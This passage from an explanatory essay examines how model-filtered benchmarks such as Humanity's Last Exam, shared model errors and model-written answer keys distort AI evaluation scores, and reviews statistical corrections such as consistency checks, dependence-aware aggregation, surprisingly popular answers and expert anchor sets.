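In the example, keeping only the questions that the models got wrong according to the original key leaves 110 questions. The key is wrong on 20 of them, so its error rate rises from 3 to 18 percent. The rate would be even higher with stronger models. If they made only 20 real mistakes instead of 90, the key would be wrong on half of the 40 remaining questions.

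Humanity's Last Exam used such a filter, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers. The writers made more than 70,000 attempts to produce a question that several leading models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers and organisers reduced these to the 2,500 public questions and a private set. The writers of the best 50 questions received $5,000 for each one.

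Selecting questions that models fail can turn a small rate of honest mistakes into a large one. If 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer and the models failed all of them, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 that the models failed, or 16 percent. The human reviewers would then have to catch them. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Ríos also traces the high error rate to the rule for selecting questions.

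Even with a perfect key, the scores would depend on which models were used to filter the questions. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 questions, including 40 that both fail. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 60 percent. If the test is made only of the second model's failures, the scores are reversed, although the two models are equally accurate on the full 1,000 questions.

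Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges that early scores were low partly by design. GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent, while the later GPT-5 scored 25.3 percent. Some of that rise must reflect better models, but a later model also benefits if it fails on different questions from the models used to filter the questions. Chandra and colleagues avoided this effect by keeping problems that AI agents could solve.

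### Six unanimous errors, inspected one by one

Auditors rarely publish their findings on each unanimous failure, but Liu did in July 2026 for the panel described earlier, which consists of four models from different developers. Liu argues that such a panel can choose correct solutions better than *trained graders*, which are models trained to score solutions. Four trained graders chose from the same twelve candidate solutions as the panel. They scored 92.8 to 95.6 percent on MATH-500, against the panel's 96.6, and 26.8 to 32.3 percent on GPQA, against the panel's 35.9.

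On both tests, the panel's lead over the best grader could be due to chance. The panel also had more information, because its four large models solved each problem themselves, while the graders only read the candidates. The result still supports using consensus to choose answers when there is no labelled data for training a grader.

The panel's unanimous errors on GPQA, counted earlier, came from six of its 198 questions.

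| Question | The panel's answer | The key's answer | Liu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidity during a titration | The key's two values, in a sentence | Two values | Grading fault |
| Choice of several options | "1, 2, and 4" | "1, 2, 4" | Grading fault |
| Enthalpy of formation, an energy | 1900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g | Shared error |
| Source of an absorption line in space | The 21 cm line of hydrogen | Cold atomic gas between the stars | Shared error |
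| Revolutions in a particle accelerator | 2,500 | 3,536 | Shared error |
| Product of a chemical reaction | Right compound, incomplete description of its 3D structure | Full description | Shared error |

Liu attributes the four shared errors to conventions or rules of thumb that all the models apply, such as stating an enthalpy per mole. This explanation fits the accelerator question well, because the two answers differ by a factor of √2, which suggests a different assumption about the acceleration more than an arithmetic error.

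The enthalpy question is less convincing. Liu says the two answers are the same quantity in different units, so the models were wrong only if the question asked for energy per gram. Liu also took the key as correct for all four questions and doesn't report having an independent expert solve them again, so a shared misconception is only a plausible explanation for the four disagreements with the key.

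Liu's figures imply that the panel was unanimous on about 26 GPQA questions and right on 20 of them, or 77 percent. Counting the two misgraded answers as correct raises this to 85 percent, and counting the enthalpy answer as well raises it to 88 percent.

Liu also reports no unanimous errors in 530 mathematics problems, which conflicts with the 0.4 percent given earlier for MATH-500, or two problems.

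### Whose rejected answers get a second look

When contestants answer in their own words, a key can be incomplete as well as wrong. The puzzles in *The Shared Word* give three clues to one Dutch word, and a program accepts only the words in the key. One puzzle's clues were a caregiver, a member of a religious order and a relative. The key listed "zuster" (sister), but "broeder" (brother) fits equally well.

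The researchers found such cases by reading every rejected answer from three models and one person, and they added four words to the key. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol had each given three of these words, worth 1.5 percentage points on a test of 200 puzzles, and the person had given one. They then realised that checking only a few contestants was unfair, because other contestants would get credit for any of the four words they had given but not for other valid words that nobody had read.

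The experiments had produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to read, so the researchers read every remaining answer that occurred at least six times. They accepted three of these 532 answers, all plurals or verb forms of the intended word, and scored everyone again. The scores changed only slightly.

This is much fairer than the first round, but it still favours the models. Each model saw every puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order, so a model that kept giving the same unusual word could reach six occurrences on its own. Each puzzle had only three human answers, so a participant who gave an unusual but valid word would get credit only if models had given it too, except for the one person whose answers the researchers had read in full.

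### What an unbiased audit would sample

An unbiased audit draws its items at random from the whole test, including items where every contestant agrees with the key. Random sampling finds few errors per hour of work because most answers in the key are right. Auditors can save effort by checking every disagreement and a random share of the agreements, then weighting the results.

In the example with 1,000 items, auditors would check all 110 disagreements and, say, 89 of the 890 agreements. They would find 20 wrong entries among the disagreements and, on average, one among the agreements. Because they checked a tenth of the agreements, they would count that one as ten, which gives the correct total of 30. A sample of 89 would miss all ten about a third of the time, so finding no errors in the sampled agreements doesn't prove there are none among the rest.

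The auditors should also solve each question before they see the key or any contestant's answer. Otherwise they may adopt a wrong answer because several strong models gave it. For open questions, they should read a random sample of the same size from each contestant, human or machine, including both accepted and rejected answers.

A random audit can correct the answer key of a test like Humanity's Last Exam, but it can't make the scores independent of the models used to filter the questions. That would require adding back the questions that those models answered correctly.

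## Corrections that have been tested

Checking an answer key by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for corrections that need few or no outside answers.

### Leaving a contestant out of its own reference

The easiest correction is to score each system or expert against an answer key built only from the others' answers, so that none gets credit for agreeing with itself. Suppose three systems answer yes/no questions by tossing coins. Each matches the majority of the three 75 percent of the time, because its own vote decides the result whenever the other two split. It matches either of the other systems alone only 50 percent of the time. The inflation shrinks as the group grows, but with 15 coin-tossers, each would still match the majority about 60 percent of the time.

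*The One-Word Census* (2026) scores 105 language models in this way, measuring how unusual each model's answers are compared with those of the other 104. Phi-4 was the most unusual, and about a third of its answers came from no other model. A reference built from the other models' answers works here because the researchers wanted to know how conventional each model is, not whether its answers are correct.

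Other models' answers can also be a better guide to the correct answer than a model's own. In Liu's experiment, a panel of models chose among twelve candidate solutions by Qwen3-235B to problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Whenever the twelve included a correct solution, the panel picked a correct one, but Qwen's most common answer was not always correct on those problems.

Excluding a system from its own baseline doesn't remove errors it shares with the others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that missed a question usually chose the same wrong option, so removing one of the 15 models from the vote would seldom correct a wrong majority. In the earlier peer-grading example, the five models never graded themselves, but the ranking was still wrong.

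Excluding the model that wrote the answer key from the ranking isn't enough either. Suppose the key comes from a model that is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. A matches the key on those 80 and on the 15 questions they both get wrong, so it scores 95. B scores only 85, although it is more accurate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that the ranking always reverses when every ranked model is right wherever the key is right. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models of 2024, the order changed a lot, even though 79 percent of those answers were correct, but it did not fully reverse.

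### Checks on complementary claims

Logic can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If one claim is that 61 is less than 72 and another is that it is greater, exactly one of them is true, so an evaluator that accepts both has made a mistake. If two evaluators both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of claim pairs on which this happens the *consistency floor*, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower than this share.

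Suppose two evaluators judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them.

| What both evaluators accept | Pairs | What the verdicts prove without an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | 6 | A shared error |
| Only the false claim | 4 | Nothing |
| Only the true claim | 90 | Nothing |

Someone without the answers sees 6 contradictions and 94 pairs with consistent verdicts. False agreement is therefore at least 6 percent, but it could be as high as 100 percent because all 94 consistent verdicts might be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no tighter limits follow from the verdicts alone.

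The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on the evaluators. Language models tended to answer "yes" to these claims, which produces many contradictions. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for this, the floor accounted for between 30 and 78 percent of false agreement, depending on the dataset. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activations instead, it accounted for between 5 and 77 percent. They had trained this method on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers, so when it erred, it often got both claims wrong. Training an evaluator to be consistent can therefore lower the floor without removing the shared errors.

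The guarantee also depends on well-formed pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, accepting both is correct and does not prove an error. Many questions have no natural complement.

The floor doesn't show which of the consistent verdicts are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used labelled claims to train a program that ranks jointly accepted claims by how likely they are to be false. Between 31 and 48 percent of the claims in its top tenth were false, compared with 5 to 18 percent in a random selection. The ranking was much less accurate on datasets it had not been trained on.

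### Aggregation that allows for dependence

A statistical model can discount agreement between judges who tend to err together. But an analyst who has only the scores can't detect an error common to all the judges without assuming something about the form of the errors.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that a judge's score depends on the answer's quality, on other hidden factors such as length that sway several judges, and on direct links between individual judges. Their program inverts the table of covariances between the judges' scores. In the inverted table, direct links appear as a few isolated entries, and hidden factors appear as patterns across many judges. The program separates the two, treats the strongest hidden factor as quality, and weights the judges accordingly.

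The program depends on judges responding to quality more strongly than to anything else they have in common. If they respond more strongly to length, the program will label length as quality. When this is a concern, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify which factor is quality.

The proof also requires the judges' sensitivities to quality to be orthogonal to their sensitivities to every other factor, meaning that the products of the two sensitivities add up to zero across the panel. In the simplest case, that rules out a panel in which every judge rewards both quality and length, because all the products would be positive. The proof still holds if the violation is small, but a strong preference for length throughout the panel would not be a small violation.

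Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of the method on 12 datasets with human labels, using 11 to 20 small language models as judges. The version for continuous scores had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings, and its error was on average 17 percent lower than that of simple averaging. The largest reported gain, 26.8 percent, is over a majority vote. Simple averaging did better than the vote on that dataset, and the gain over averaging was only 9 percent.

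On the six datasets with yes/no labels or pairwise preferences, the continuous version beat averaging on three and lost on three. Its worst result was 54 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for averaging. The version designed for discrete labels beat averaging on all six.

Another test used answers with emojis or a fake citation added, which left their meaning unchanged. The averaged scores moved by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale for the emojis and 0.33 for the citation. The corrected scores moved by 0.38 and 0.23, so the method removed only about a quarter of the effect.

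Balasubramanian and colleagues use an *Ising model*, a formula that physicists developed to describe magnets, for yes/no votes. The probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is proportional to

exp(Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k)

Here J_j is 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, h_j is how strongly that judge leans toward "yes" individually, and W_jk is how strongly judges j and k tend to vote "yes" together. Both h and W can depend on whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". A program estimates h and W without labels by alternately guessing the true answers and updating the estimates.

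Two "yes" votes out of three can be evidence for "no". In an example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, the second and third judges tend to agree when the true answer is "no" and to disagree when it is "yes". If the first judge votes "no" and the other two vote "yes", the majority is "yes", but this pattern of votes is more common when the answer is "no".

With six judges, this method was more accurate than a weighted majority vote. Accuracy rose from 82 to 90 percent on search relevance, from 72 to 79 percent on toxic comments and from 61 to 68 percent on the accuracy of news summaries. A later version with more judges produced gains of similar size.

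The formula assumes that all dependence operates through pairs of judges, so it would fit Chen's two imaginary groups identically, despite their different all-wrong rates. It also needs at least as many independent frequencies as unknowns, which takes at least five judges. Three judges supply seven frequencies for 13 unknowns, while six supply 63 for 43. Even with enough judges, a good fit doesn't prove that the answers are right, and Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking the method's predictions on a small labelled set.

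### Surprisingly popular answers

A majority vote overrules a minority even when the minority is better informed. To identify such minorities, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each voter for an answer and a prediction of how others will vote, then choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

Suppose 60 percent of a group think that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expect 90 percent of the group to say so. The other 40 percent know that it is Canberra, but expect 70 percent to say Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82 percent. Only 60 percent actually say Sydney, so it is less popular than predicted and the rule gives Canberra as the answer.

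*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains why it helps to ask voters to predict how others will vote. If 60 percent of voters say Sydney is Australia's capital, that result means little unless we know how people would have voted if Sydney really were the capital. Nearly everyone would probably have chosen it, and the predictions provide evidence of that. The rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, works only if some voters know the truth and also know that most others don't.

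People often meet this condition. MIT News reports that the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote in tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. In an early test on language models, *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the idea to the probabilities a single model assigns to different answers. This improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2.

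Later tests with several newer models were less favourable. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers from each of five open models to every question in four sets of yes/no questions. None of the five voting rules tested, including the surprisingly popular rule, was consistently better than a single answer. The models predicted each other's answers better than they identified the truth, so there were few informed minorities for the rule to detect.

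The opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80 percent of the time on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but did no better than chance on the other sets, so reversing the answer isn't a useful rule. The exam's designers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, and reversing almost any answer that models favour should work well on yes/no questions selected this way.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, studied a variant that estimates the predictions from how often the models' answers match across many questions. They proved that if errors are independent, the correct answer's expected lead is smaller under the surprisingly popular rule than under a majority vote. Independent models that beat chance have no shared misconception to correct, so subtracting the expected votes mostly discards useful agreement.

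Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the adjustment, subtracting the votes they would expect if the other models had given different answers. In a simulation, four independent models answered two-option questions with accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. The original rule was right on 79.9 percent of questions, a majority vote on 85.1 percent and the reversed rule on 90.5 percent. On MMLU, with four real models, the reversed rule scored 90.0 percent, compared with 89.3 percent for a majority vote and 91.0 percent for the best single model.

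The researchers also tried weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, as estimated from agreement between the models. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, this raised accuracy from 17.2 to 24.8 percent, about the 25 percent expected from guessing randomly among the four options. A low score was expected because the researchers had selected questions that the models got wrong, but the correction still left most of the shared errors in place.

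The predictions may still be useful for judging how certain a verdict is. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested the surprisingly popular rule and related methods on four models' judgments of 871 code-review items. All the methods were about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, but their confidence was closer to their accuracy, with a calibration error 21 to 32 percent lower.

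### A few expert marks and many cheap ones

An anchor set allows an evaluator to measure a judge's bias instead of making assumptions about it. The judge marks a large number of answers, and experts mark a small random sample that the judge also marks. The estimate is

average cheap mark on the large set + average of (expert mark − cheap mark) on the anchor set

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. The second term estimates the negative of the judge's bias, so adding it removes the bias on average, whatever causes the judge's errors.

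Suppose a model judge marks 10,000 answers from each of two contestants, and experts mark another 200 from each.

| | Contestant X | Contestant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, 10,000 answers | 88% | 88% |
| Judge's pass rate, anchor set | 87% | 87% |
| Experts' pass rate, anchor set | 78% | 90% |
| Corrected estimate | 79% | 91% |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 2.5 points | 2.7 points |
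| Standard error using the experts' marks alone | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

The judge rates the two contestants equally, but their corrected estimates differ by 12 points. The standard errors are based on the assumption that the judge wrongly passed 22 of X's anchor answers and wrongly failed 4, and that it wrongly passed 12 of Y's and wrongly failed 18. For Y, the simple correction is less precise than an estimate that doesn't use the judge.

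The evaluator can avoid that loss by giving the judge's marks less weight. Each contestant has 200 expert marks. With the best weight, combining these with the judge's marks is as informative as having about 300 expert marks for X, but only about 215 for Y. The judge's 10,000 marks for Y therefore add as much information as about 15 expert marks.

Dorner and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong marks, no unbiased method that uses only the two kinds of mark can multiply the value of the expert marks by more than

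1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the expert marks and the judge's marks. They also show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge matches the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the contestant is right. The factor is then at most two. An evaluator who needs 1,000 expert marks for a given precision would still need at least 500, even with unlimited marks from the judge.

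This case is common in tests of new models, since a new model is often at least as good as the available judges. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model being tested can save more. If it makes half as many, the limit on the factor rises from two to four. Savings can also be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor usually stayed below two, even for some judges stronger than the model they judged. It exceeded two when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a pass or fail verdict raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

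Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with experts on almost every answer without reducing the number of expert marks needed. A judge that agrees with them on 85 percent of answers can also overstate one system's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so the evaluator has to measure the judge's bias separately for each system.

The correction can't remove mistakes in the anchor set. If the experts see the judge's verdicts first and adopt some of its errors, those errors remain in the corrected score. Errors also remain if the anchor answers are easier than the rest.

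### An offset learned from other groups

Sometimes outside answers exist for similar groups but not for the group of interest. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether a correction carries over from one group to another. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared the share of simulated respondents who chose each option with the results of real surveys.

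Error shared by the six models accounted for 58 percent of the variance in their errors. About two thirds of that shared error was the same in every country. For example, the models might overestimate support for a policy by 20 percentage points everywhere.

Zerhoudi calculated the average error for each question and option in seven countries and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five. The mean error in those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting the offsets of unrelated questions instead raised the error to 24.6 points, so the improvement came from correcting each question for its own bias. Disagreement among the models did not change, even though their estimates became more accurate.

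The remaining error is still above Zerhoudi's acceptable limit of 10 points. Some of it is shared error that varies by country, so averaging over other countries can't remove it. The offset also requires real answers to the same question from elsewhere, so it can't correct a simulated survey on a question that nobody has yet asked people.

Subtracting one country's estimate from another's cancels the constant part of the error and requires no human data. The average error was 0.166 for differences between countries and 0.199 for single-country estimates. Disagreement among the models was also a better warning sign of error for differences than for single-country estimates. Of the comparisons that the data could settle, 63.7 percent were wrong by more than 10 points. Excluding the 20 percent of comparisons on which the models disagreed most lowered this to 54.8 percent.

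### What an evaluator should publish

Evaluators who draw a baseline from the systems or experts being evaluated should name every contributor to it, including model versions. They should state whether any system or expert under evaluation helped to write the reference, set the difficulty levels, fill the gaps or assign the grades, and whether any was derived from a contributor or learned from a contributor's output. If people checked the reference, evaluators should also say whether those people had already seen the answers being evaluated.

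Evaluators should also publish the results with and without each contributor. In the peer-grading example, the three models that share a misconception score 85 percent and the two that are always right score 77.5 percent. If one of the three stops grading, the other two fall to 80 percent and the two accurate models rise to tie them. If one of the accurate models stops grading instead, the three rise to 90 percent and the other accurate model falls to 70 percent. These changes show that the ranking depends on who grades, but they don't show who is right. Evaluators should also try removing whole model families.

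When contestants receive a forecast, a draft or a ranked list to work from, the results should include the score for submitting it unchanged, as with the market price on ForecastBench. If a model wrote the answer key, copying that model's answers would earn full marks. Evaluators should therefore publish the model's accuracy on an anchor set, the size of that set and how they chose it.
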